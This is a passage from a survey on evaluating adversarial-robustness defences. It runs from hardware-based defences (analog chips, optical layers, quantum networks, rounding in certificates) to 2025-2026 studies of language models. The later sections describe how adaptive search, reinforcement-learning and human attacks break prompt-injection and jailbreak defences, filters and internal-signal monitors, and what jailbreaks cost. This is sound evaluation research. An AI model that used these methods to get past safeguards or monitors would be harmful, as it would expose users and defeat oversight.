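| Analog chip | 84.31% | On the software model of the chip |

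The attacks were PGD, Square Attack and a one-pixel attack, which changes a very small part of the image and needs no gradients. The success rate counted only images that the platform had classified correctly before the attack. Retraining with noise made the network harder to attack, the digital chip was harder still, and all three attacks succeeded least often on the analog chip. In a simulation, the analog chip's noise also gave some extra robustness to a language model with about 125 million parameters, which was too large for the real chip.

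The last row of the table weakens the comparison. Attacks on every other platform were computed on that platform, whereas attacks on the chip were transferred from a model that had similar noise but not the chip's own programming errors.

### Attacking with measurements from the chip

Lammie and colleagues therefore also carried out a hardware-in-the-loop attack, which uses measurements from the physical chip:

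1. The attacker sends 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar and records the outputs.
2. From these, the attacker estimates the weights that the crossbar really contains. If *x_b* is an input and *ỹ_b* the measured output, the estimate is the table of weights that best reproduces the measurements:

$$\hat{G} = \arg\min_{G} \sum_{b=1}^{2000} \lVert G x_b - \tilde{y}_b \rVert_2$$

3. The attacker runs an image through the chip and records the inputs to every layer and the final scores.
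4. The attacker builds a digital proxy of the network, inserts the estimated weights and recorded values, and computes the gradient on the proxy. Where a step has no useful derivative, the attacker uses BPDA.
5. The attacker changes the image accordingly, runs the new version through the chip, and repeats the process.

If a column had only two weights, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would reveal them directly. A column of IBM's crossbar has 256 weights, so 2,000 measurements give almost eight per weight, and much of the read noise cancels out. The attack is slow because each step depends on the previous one, and the conductances drift while it runs. Lammie and colleagues used 1,000 test images, 100 from each class.

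For both PGD and the one-pixel attack, examples made with the chip fooled it more often than examples made with its software model, but less often than attacks fooled the digital chip. Lammie and colleagues concluded that some robustness remains even when the attacker has full access. They expect this robustness to decrease as engineers make the devices less noisy, and suggest that designers could add noise on purpose.

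### How strong was the attack on the chip?

The remaining difference could come from the network's robustness or from a weakness in the attack. At each step the attacker ran the image through the chip once, so the recorded values contained that run's read noise. Attacks on randomised defences usually average gradients over repeated runs, but the published procedure does not. The 2,000 measurements reduce the noise in the estimated weights but not in the values recorded for each image.

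It is also unclear whether the attacks converged. To compare platforms, Lammie and colleagues plotted the success rate as they increased the number of steps and the budget together, so attacks with a small budget also had few steps.

One of their simulations casts doubt on randomness as the explanation. They compared noise that stays fixed with noise that changes at every calculation, and adjusted both to reduce clean accuracy by the same amount. Attacks succeeded about equally often against both. With fixed noise the network is deterministic, so an attacker who knows the noise can use ordinary gradients. If unpredictability protected the chip, the changing noise should have helped more. Either the noisy network is slightly more robust in itself, or the attack did not make full use of the fixed noise.

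Programming noise is also hard to keep secret. A chip's owner can replace the programming errors by writing the weights again, but the hardware-in-the-loop attack recovers them from measurements. The errors might stay hidden from a remote attacker who sees only final answers, but assuming such an attacker makes the threat model weaker. Read noise is a legitimate source of randomness because it is new in every calculation.

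Lammie and colleagues point out that the attack requires detailed knowledge of the hardware, and that its results are specific to one chip and so of little use for attacking many at once. These limits would hinder a criminal in practice, but they do not justify reporting a higher robust accuracy against an attacker with full access.

### An optical layer with hidden weights

Optical defences rely more openly on a secret. *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (2021) placed an optical processor inside a neural network. It sends light through a fixed random medium, which mixes the inputs with weights that nobody chose or recorded.

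Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021), in *ROPUST*, added an optical processor to nine robust models from RobustBench and trained them a little further. Without knowing the optical weights, neither an attacker nor the training procedure could compute ordinary gradients. The training therefore used direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to each layer through fixed random connections. Robustness improved against four attacks, with no loss of clean accuracy.

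Testing the components separately showed that the gain came from the hidden weights and the training method. Cappelli and colleagues also tried to recover the weights. A camera records the brightness of light but not its phase (the position of the wave in its cycle), so an attacker has to infer the phase from many measurements. The defence still helped against the best recovery methods they tried.

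This shows that the weights were hard to recover in 2021, but they stay the same from one query to the next, so better measurements could reveal more of them. An evaluator can find out how much of the robustness depends on keeping the weights secret by simulating the optical layer with known weights and giving them to the attacker. Any gain in robustness that remains comes from the training method.

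### A quantum branch that ignores the image

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. A qubit can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1, but measuring it gives either 0 or 1, each with some probability. Hybrid networks combine a small quantum circuit with an ordinary network, and several studies have reported that they resist adversarial examples better than ordinary networks.

In *QShield*, Azimi, Prakash and colleagues (2026) designed a hybrid network of this kind and tested whether its quantum part was responsible for its robustness. The network adds a little random noise to the image and passes it to an ordinary classifier. It converts the classifier's scores into settings for a small simulated quantum circuit, then mixes the circuit's output with the classifier's answer. Standard attacks succeeded less often against the hybrid than against the ordinary network in 94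 of 96 comparisons.

Before designing stronger attacks, Azimi and colleagues worked out what the circuit computes. They proved that ordinary random bits can reproduce its measurements exactly, even though its qubits become entangled. They also found that the circuit receives almost no information about the image. The network treats the scores as a vector, rescales it to a standard length and rotates it to a new random direction each time, so the result reveals nothing about the original direction. The quantum branch therefore adds random values from the same distribution whatever the image shows.

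The analysis also gave them a short formula for the circuit's output. Simulating the circuit had made most attacks ten to a hundred times slower or more. With the formula, a gradient cost at most twice as much as for the ordinary network, so they could afford 30 attacks. The table shows the hybrid's lead in robust accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns of results average four versions of the hybrid, and the last comes from one version that they trained again five times:

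| Dataset and budget | Lead under APGD with 10 steps | Lead under the 30 adaptive attacks | Lead over an ordinary network trained with the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 32 | 11.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| OrganAMNIST (body scans), 8 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 0.5 |

The leads in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero, and the quantum components had no reproducible effect. On CIFAR-10, adding the noise to an ordinary network raised its robust accuracy by 4.6 points, and removing it from the hybrid lowered the hybrid's by 4.1 points. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, larger than the CIFAR-10 budget of 2/255, or 0.008.

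At the standard budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10, every model without adversarial training had close to zero robust accuracy. Adversarial training gave the ordinary network a lead of 38 to 87 points over the hybrid at these budgets.

In the same study, randomness disrupted Square Attack more than PGD. Averaging gradients over ten runs raised PGD's success rate by at most 2.6 points, and most of the fall in accuracy came from using 100 steps instead of 10. Square Attack, which accepts or rejects each change by comparing single outputs, did far worse on the randomised networks than on copies with the circuit's random choices fixed. If analog chips behave similarly, the lack of averaging may have affected IBM's one-pixel attack more than its PGD attack.

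Azimi and colleagues then tested a second design. Its quantum circuit did receive information about the image and could not be imitated by ordinary random bits. They found no gradient masking, but training had reduced the circuit's contribution almost to nothing, and the circuit did no better than an ordinary component in its place.

### Noise on real quantum processors

In *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 20 physical qubits to tell a handwritten Q from a T. They repeatedly measured one qubit and averaged the results to get a value *z* between −1 and 1, whose sign gave the answer. Their robustness score for the quantum network was 64 times that of a small ordinary network. They attributed the higher score to hardware noise, which weakens the gradients, and called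 the noise a natural "gradient mask".

Gradient masking is a reason to distrust a robustness result, and the score used here is vulnerable to it. The score depends on how much an attack changes the log-odds ln((1 + *z*)/(1 − *z*)), not on whether the answer changes. Suppose an attack with a perturbation strength of 0.5 moves *z* from 0.8 to −0.2. The log-odds change by 2.6, and the score for this image is about 0.005. If noise shrinks every output to a tenth of its size, the same attack moves *z* from 0.08 to −0.02, the log-odds change by only 0.2, and the score rises to 0.40. The network appears more than 70 times as robust, although the attack changes its answer in both cases.

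Zhang and colleagues also simulated quantum networks without noise and found no consistent advantage over ordinary networks. The simulated quantum networks scored between 0.040 and 0.105. The researchers contrasted this with about 0.33 on the real processor, but that network had been adversarially trained. Without that training, the processor's score on the same task was 0.0089, lower than in the simulations. The simulated circuits were also much smaller, with three qubits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

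Adversarial examples computed in a simulator can change a classifier's answers about as often on real quantum hardware. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues trained a four-qubit classifier to recognise attempts to overload a network with traffic. They computed adversarial examples in a noiseless simulator, then ran them on IBM's 156-qubit Fez processor. With a perturbation budget of 0.30, the simulator predicted that 30% would succeed, and 28% did. With a budget of 0.50, it predicted 70%, and 74% succeeded. The processor classified all 50 unaltered examples correctly, so the misclassifications came from the attack and not from hardware errors.

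In simulations with increasing noise, clean accuracy fell only from 89.2% without noise to 88.2% at the highest level, but the attack success rate rose from 33.3% to 53.3%. The noisy classifiers placed more examples close to the boundary between the two answers. Ajmal and colleagues conclude that device noise "should not be treated as a defense". Their hardware test used a small circuit and only 50 examples for each budget. Noise may disrupt attacks more in larger circuits, but it would also disrupt correct answers more.

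### Quantum search as an attack

An attacker might instead use a quantum computer to search for adversarial examples. Suppose one in 10¹² of the permitted images fools a network. Random guessing takes about 10¹² tries on average. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method from the 1990s, needs far fewer:

1. The attacker prepares a superposition of 10¹² candidate changes, which takes about 40 qubits. Each candidate has an amplitude of one in a million, and its probability is the square of its amplitude.
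2. The quantum computer runs the network on the whole superposition and reverses the sign of the amplitude of any candidate that produces a wrong answer.
3. A further operation reflects every amplitude about the average, which makes the marked candidate's amplitude larger and the others slightly smaller.
4. The computer repeats steps 2 and 3, and finally measures the qubits to obtain one candidate.

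If *N* is the number of candidates and one of them is adversarial, the chance of finding it after *k* rounds is

$$P(k) = \sin^2\!\left(\frac{2k+1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

to a very good approximation. After 100,000 rounds the chance is about 4%, compared with one in ten million for the same number of random guesses. It reaches almost 100% after (π/4)√*N* rounds, which is about 785,000. The computer must complete all of them without measuring the qubits or losing the superposition.

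Splitting the guesses among a million ordinary processors leaves each with about a million tries, similar to the number of rounds one quantum computer needs. Grover rounds must run one after another, so splitting the search among many quantum computers helps much less.

### Why gradients usually make quantum search unnecessary

The advantage of Grover's algorithm assumes that the searcher can only submit candidates and see which ones work. *Opening the Black Box Inside Grover's Algorithm* (Stoudenmire and Waintal, 2024) shows that the advantage is not automatic once the searcher also has the code that checks candidates. For example, nobody needs to try every whole number to solve *b*² − 26*b* + 169 = 0, because algebra gives the answer, 13.

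A white-box attacker has the network's code and can compute gradients from it. In the earlier example, a unit adds up 3,072 inputs with equally large weights. Random changes to the inputs shift the sum by seven times the typical amount about once in 10¹² tries. Changing each input according to the sign of its weight shifts the sum by up to 55 times that typical amount. A single gradient step can therefore find an example that would take 10¹² random guesses or 785,000 rounds of quantum search.

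Real networks are not linear, but PGD usually needs hundreds of steps at most. Where gradients fail, an attacker can often repair them with BPDA or use a substitute network. Quantum search would matter most for a model that resists these methods but still has adversarial examples that are rare but not too rare. A cryptographic backdoor is too well hidden for quantum search to find. If only one of 2⁵¹² possible signatures triggers it, Grover's algorithm needs about 10⁷⁷ rounds. An attacker with a large quantum computer would do better to break the signature scheme, if it is an older kind that quantum computers threaten.

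### What present quantum computers can do

Today's quantum computers are far from running such a search. If one run of a small network takes a billion gates (elementary quantum operations) and the computer performs a million gates a second, one run takes 17 minutes and 785,000 runs take 25 years. To finish without an error, the computer would need an error rate of about one in 10¹⁵ gates. A typical two-qubit gate on IBM's Fez fails about once in a thousand operations. Error correction could reduce the rate, but it needs many physical qubits for each reliable one.

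Stoudenmire and Waintal reach a similar conclusion for searches that are hard for ordinary computers. Even with very optimistic assumptions about future hardware, they estimate that such a search would take thousands of years and require an error rate per step below 10⁻¹⁵. The experiments they cite used at most five qubits, enough to search 32 candidates.

The survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) treats quantum attacks on ordinary models as a separate field and omits them because so few researchers have studied them. Quantum computers might also help defenders. *Quantum Robustness Verification* (2022) proposes dividing the work of certifying a ReLU network between a quantum and an ordinary computer. It presents the method as a proof of concept because the quantum hardware of the time could not compete with ordinary solvers.

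### Certificates that fail through rounding

A valid certificate holds against attackers with quantum computers too, but most proofs describe exact arithmetic, while real processors round their results.

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, so a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 in this format gets 100,000,000. Suppose one layer of a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and the next subtracts it, so that in exact arithmetic the output equals the input. For inputs between 0.5 and 1, a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would certify that the output never falls below 0.5, but the real network outputs 0. A dishonest developer could use such a pair of layers to switch off part of a network without affecting its certificate.

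Rounding can also matter in a network that wasn't built to exploit it. At the edge of a certified region, the right class may lead by less than the rounding error, so an attacker can search there for an image that changes the computed answer. The answer may also depend on the order in which numbers are added. Adding 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 in that order can give 0, but adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so a certificate checked on one may fail on another.

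The remedy is to include the error in the proof. Suppose the right class leads by *m*, the lead shrinks by at most *L* for each unit of distance, and any computed lead may be wrong by up to *e*. The safe distance is then

$$R = \frac{m - 2e}{L}$$

The error counts twice because it can affect both the original image and the altered one. With a lead of 0.9 and *L* = 2, a rounding error of 0.00001 reduces the distance from 0.45 to 0.44999, which hardly matters unless an attacker aims for the edge of that distance. On an analog chip with errors of up to 0.1, the distance falls to 0.35. Read noise may have no firm upper limit, in which case the certificate can hold only with a stated probability.

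The proof behind randomised smoothing assumes noise that can take any real value, but a computer draws noise from a finite set of numbers and rounds again when it adds the noise to the image. The noisy copies can therefore retain traces of the original image that the proof does not account for.

### Testing a defence that depends on its hardware

The usual evaluation needs several changes when a defence runs on an unusual device:

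- **State which hardware the attacker has.** An attacker may have only the intended weights, another chip of the same type, or the defended chip itself. The evaluator should report accuracy for each case and use the lowest figure for a white-box claim.
- **Attack a noise-free copy as well.** The evaluator can measure the chip's fixed errors, build them into a digital copy and leave out the read noise. Adversarial examples for this copy may also work on the chip, especially where noise disrupts query-based attacks.
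- **Decide what counts as a wrong answer.** If a chip misclassifies an image in 3 of 20 runs, it is 85% accurate on that image on average, but an attacker who can resubmit the image will soon get a wrong answer.
- **Increase steps and repeated measurements separately.** With the budget fixed, the evaluator should increase each until accuracy stops falling. A slow device is a reason to build a faster copy for the attack, and its slowness should not count as robustness.
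- **Train an ordinary network with the same noise.** This shows whether the device adds anything that a few lines of software could not. Azimi and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points, so one network of each kind is not enough to detect a small gain.
- **Check for drift.** Lammie and colleagues alternated clean and adversarial images, so that a gradual change in the chip would affect both. In a long attack, the evaluator also has to estimate the weights again from time to time.
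- **Test enough images.** If measured accuracy is 50%, the margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 images and 14 points with 50. Many of the gains claimed for unusual hardware are smaller than 14 points.

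## 2025 and 2026: adaptive attacks on language model defences

Evaluations of image classifiers usually limit how far an attacker may change a picture, but evaluations of language models seldom limit what an attacker may write, whether the attack is a jailbreak or a prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the model's developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while it works for someone else.

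Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that security is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models than it was for image classifiers. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker cannot shift a word slightly along a gradient. A small change in wording can also alter the reply unpredictably. Attacks often have no original prompt to stay close to, so researchers have no agreed counterpart to epsilon, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image.

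It is also hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Even people may be unable to tell whether a model's instructions for a bomb would work. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge the replies, but some of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. An attack may also fool the judge along with the model. If a defence filters its output with the same judge that scores it, it will get a perfect score however many harmful replies the judge misses. Evaluators also have to measure usefulness, because a model can be safe simply by refusing every request.

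Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to advance scientific understanding. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow, exactly defined problems, like the earlier problem of small changes to pixels. They also mention the more hopeful view that preventing one kind of behaviour in every context may be simpler than classifying every image correctly.

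### Which sanity tests carry over

Most tests on the 2019 checklist still work wherever an evaluator can tell which of two attacks should be stronger.

| Test for image attacks | Use with language models |
|---|---|
| The attack succeeds once the defence is removed | Carries over |
| The attack breaks models known to be weak | Carries over |
| Results combine the best attack on each input | Carries over |
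| More steps help until the attack converges | Carries over, with queries or rounds as steps |
| A larger budget never lowers the success rate | Needs a substitute for epsilon, such as queries, computing power or money |
| The attack beats random noise | Needs a substitute, such as repeating the plain request |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | Unreliable, because gradient attacks on text are weak |
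| An unlimited budget always succeeds | Fails |

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, give an example of the white-box problem. They attacked a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with 200 harmful requests and allowed ten attempts at each. A gradient attack with full access to the model succeeded on 36% of the requests, fixed templates on 86%, and rewriting by another language model on 98%. These results would strongly suggest gradient masking in an image classifier, but here they may only mean that the gradient attack is poor. The evaluator should therefore report the best result of all three.

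The test with an unlimited budget can mislead whether the attack succeeds or fails. An attacker can always succeed by asking a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker supplies, but this reveals no weakness. Some defences plan every action before the model reads any untrusted text, so a planted instruction cannot add a new action. An attack on such a defence may be working properly even if it never succeeds.

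### Twelve defences and four ways to attack them

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Those papers had usually tested the defences with fixed collections of known attacks, or with general attack programs that they did not adapt to the defence.

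The defences were of four types. Prompting defences add instructions, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Training defences teach the model to resist examples of attacks. Filters use a separate model to flag suspicious text. Secret-knowledge defences run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

Nasr and colleagues used four general methods that each propose an attack, score the result and use the score to improve the next proposal. The first follows gradients, the second uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, the third is a search in which a language model tries to improve on the best earlier attempts, and the fourth relies on people.

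They ran the search attack on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the defended model, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The median includes only scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Type | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Median queries |
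|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
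| MELON | Secret knowledge | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard held up best, but with it the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

The other four defences did no better. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a prompting defence, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack also succeeded every time against the training defences Circuit Breakers and StruQ and the secret-knowledge defence Data Sentinel. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), other researchers had already broken Circuit Breakers with only three changes to the attack used in the defence's original evaluation.

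Information about the defence still helped the attacker. Against MELON on the open model Llama 3.3, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without this information and 95% of the time with it.

When OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had no added defence, the fixed attack failed in every scenario, but the search attack succeeded in 75%. Anyone who had added a defence and tested it with the fixed attack could therefore have credited the defence with a perfect score. GPT-5 Mini is also an exception to the general failure of the defences. Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard lowered it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would overcome these defences too, but they did not test this.

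They checked every successful attack by hand because automatic scores can be wrong. Against StruQ, for example, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. This makes any language model likely to repeat the phrase, so it doesn't test the defence.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later reported lower success rates with a different attacker. Its adaptive attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded up to 50% of the time on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability. The defended model was also different, so the lower rates don't show which attacker was stronger.

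### What the human attackers added

More than 500 people took part in Nasr and colleagues' competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. For images, by contrast, simple programs had been far better than people at finding adversarial examples.

The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program ran only once. Several independent runs of the program might have closed the gap. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

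The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defence. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model that much easier to attack. The rate also depends on who entered, how hard they tried and how often they resubmitted a prompt that worked. Whether anyone succeeded, and after how many attempts, is more informative.

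### Learning from earlier attempts

Security researchers use "adaptive" differently, to describe an attacker who tries repeatedly and learns from the results (He, Wang and colleagues, *PIPETTE*, 2026).

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured the effect of letting an attacker learn from repeated attempts. Their benchmark, presented at ICML, has 21 scenarios in which a defending model has a task and a rule to keep, such as not revealing a password. An attacking model gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies, while the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Three models played both roles, in 945 contests.

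| Defender | Attacks successful in round 1 | Attacks successful within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds. The success rate was still rising when the contests ended.

These figures alone don't show that the attacker learned anything, because an attacker with an independent 1% chance of success in each round would succeed within 15 rounds 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker that couldn't see them won none of 36 with the same number of tries.

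In another control, giving the defender memory of earlier rounds reduced the attack success rate from 57% to 31%. But a real attacker can often open a new session, so a defender without memory is a reasonable default.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks, which worked again on the same model in 67% of trials but on a different model in only 12%. A collection of attacks that defeated older models can therefore make a new model look safe.

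An overall score can also hide weaknesses. In a larger follow-up, attackers got a protected secret out of Opus in 30 of 60 contests and out of Gemini in 3 of 60. But they persuaded Gemini to accept forged authority in 26 of 60 contests and never persuaded Opus to do so. Adding one paragraph about which text to trust reduced successful attacks in two forged-authority scenarios to zero but did not change the number of leaked secrets.

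*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) measures resistance to prompt injection after 150 attempts and finds that it falls as the attacking model gets stronger. A score from one year may therefore overstate resistance the next, even if the defended model has not changed.

### Computing power as a budget

Counting queries gives every attempt the same weight, although a gradient attack may use over a hundred times as much computation per attempt as a template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose counting arithmetic operations instead. Running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens (words or word fragments) takes about 2*NL* operations, so a 250-token reply from a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 trillion. They plot the share of successful attacks against the average computation used, and report how much computation an attacker needs to succeed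 half the time.

The idea of measuring how much effort it takes to break a model comes from cryptography, where this effort is called a system's "work factor". Suppose an attack succeeds against one model on the first attempt and against another on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both, but the second model takes about ten times as much effort to break.

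Against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the gradient attack needed about 400 trillion operations to succeed half the time, and templates needed 23 trillion. A real attacker would choose the templates, so the lower figure is the better estimate of the model's work factor.

Safety training can make a model harder to attack with one method but easier with another. In a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, the rewriting attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but the gradient attack's rose from 36% to 67%.

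### Scoring safeguards in dollars

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, uses money as its measure. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and recombined them automatically. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-chosen ones on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

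| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

A price is more useful to a company or government than a success rate, because they can compare it with what an attacker might be willing to spend. Prices also differ widely between models. But the low prices are averages over all the jailbreaks found, many of which resemble one another. When Timm and colleagues discounted near-duplicates and included the cost of confirming that a jailbreak was reliable, the price for Grok rose to between $102 and $206 in the four areas where they found jailbreaks. For Gemini it rose to between $307 and $581. The order of the models stayed the same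 under every setting they tried.

Expertise mattered more than these prices suggest. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the combinations the expert chose. The prices are for someone who has FAR.AI's tools and picks combinations at random.

### What "no break found below $14,200" means

The $14,200 figure comes from the same arithmetic that limits any random testing. If more than about 0.3% of all combinations worked, 1,000 random ones would have less than a 5% chance of all failing. Timm and colleagues can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% work. An attacker would then need at least 333 tries on average, and multiplying that number by the cost per try gives a lower bound on the average price.

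This is good evidence that blindly recombining these building blocks is an expensive way to attack the two models, but there could still be many working combinations. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. An attacker could also succeed for much less than $14,200. If one combination in 333 worked, about one attacker in ten would find a working one after spending $1,420 or less.

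The same bound of $14,200 appears wherever the tests found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini on biological threats, so it cannot be used to rank those models. The automated judge adds further uncertainty. It missed 24% of the jailbreaks that people recognised, so a jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests might score about 61% and not count as universal. The researchers could not measure this error on the stronger models, because their sample of replies from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no successful jailbreaks.

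The largest gap is that Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks. They left out attacks that learn from a model's replies because of their cost, although they note that these can be especially effective against the strongest models. A low price is therefore solid evidence of weakness, but a high one is little evidence of how well a model would withstand an adaptive attacker. FAR.AI similarly calls the result "not a certificate of safety" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

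The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's defences. For requests about chemical weapons, this was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would give a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and its ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

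### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

Developers often collect successful attacks and train a model to resist them. He et al. found in November 2026 that a larger collection did not always help. They used two automated attack tools on Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the practice tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. The strongest attack succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% of the time against the copy trained on the smaller one.

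The likely reason is that the tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it can earn more reward by reusing it than by looking for another. Both tools have checks to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He and colleagues instead sorted attacks by strategy and measured how well each collection explained attacks it did not contain. This measure stopped improving early for both tools.

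The larger collection gave the worse result in three of four experiments, but the evidence is weak. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the main comparison is 19 broken tasks against 11, out of 40 chosen because simple attacks had already broken them. In the other experiments, the results differed by only one or two tasks.

The finding still matters for evaluation, because a model that resisted thousands of attacks may have faced only a handful of different strategies. He and colleagues rewarded their own tool for finding new strategies. The resulting models resisted nearly all fixed attacks, and attackers who could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the difficult tasks.

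### Layers, monitoring and cost

Defenders reply that no single safeguard has to be perfect. Timm and colleagues recommend filters on a model's input and output, and monitors for its reasoning and internal signals. They link the strength of the two models that withstood attack to more than a year of work on such safeguards. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that evading several independent signals at once is harder than evading a stronger version of one.

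Layers of defence help less if they share weaknesses, as the combined image detectors did in 2017. Nasr and colleagues also bypassed combinations of filters, though they accept that filters stop unsophisticated attackers. An error in one layer can also cause a request to skip the others. In a design tested in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), a classifier wrongly cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests and passed them on with no further defence. Those 116 requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

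Monitors of a model's internal signals are also vulnerable to attackers who can compute gradients. *Revisiting JBShield* describes attacks that produced harmful replies while keeping those signals close to normal. Customers of a hosted model cannot compute its gradients, and the company hosting it can watch their behaviour over time. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search attack typically needed between 13 and 110 queries to succeed. A company that blocks an account after a few suspicious attempts could stop many such searches, unless the attacker has more accounts or practises on a similar model.

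Checks outside the model may be stronger. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary code that searched replies for secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks. Recognising a known secret is much easier than recognising a harmful action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* proposes testing programs that decide which actions a model may take against attackers who know the rules, but leaves open how well those programs would hold up.

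Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders don't need perfect robustness if they can make attacks cost more than they are worth. Nasr and colleagues object that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors is not secure in the way encryption is. Whether a high cost is enough protection depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A cost of $14,200 would deter someone who wants to steal a few hundred dollars through a planted email, but probably not a group seeking a weapon. A universal jailbreak can also be shared once it is found. An attacker who can choose between models will pay only what it costs to break the weakest one, which was $58 in FAR.AI's July tests.

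## 2025 and 2026: AI agents that write the attacks

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. According to Nasr and colleagues, the best way to attack most defences for image classifiers at that time was for a person to write and run code. AI agents can now write that code. An agent is a language model that can read files, run programs and use the results to choose its next step.

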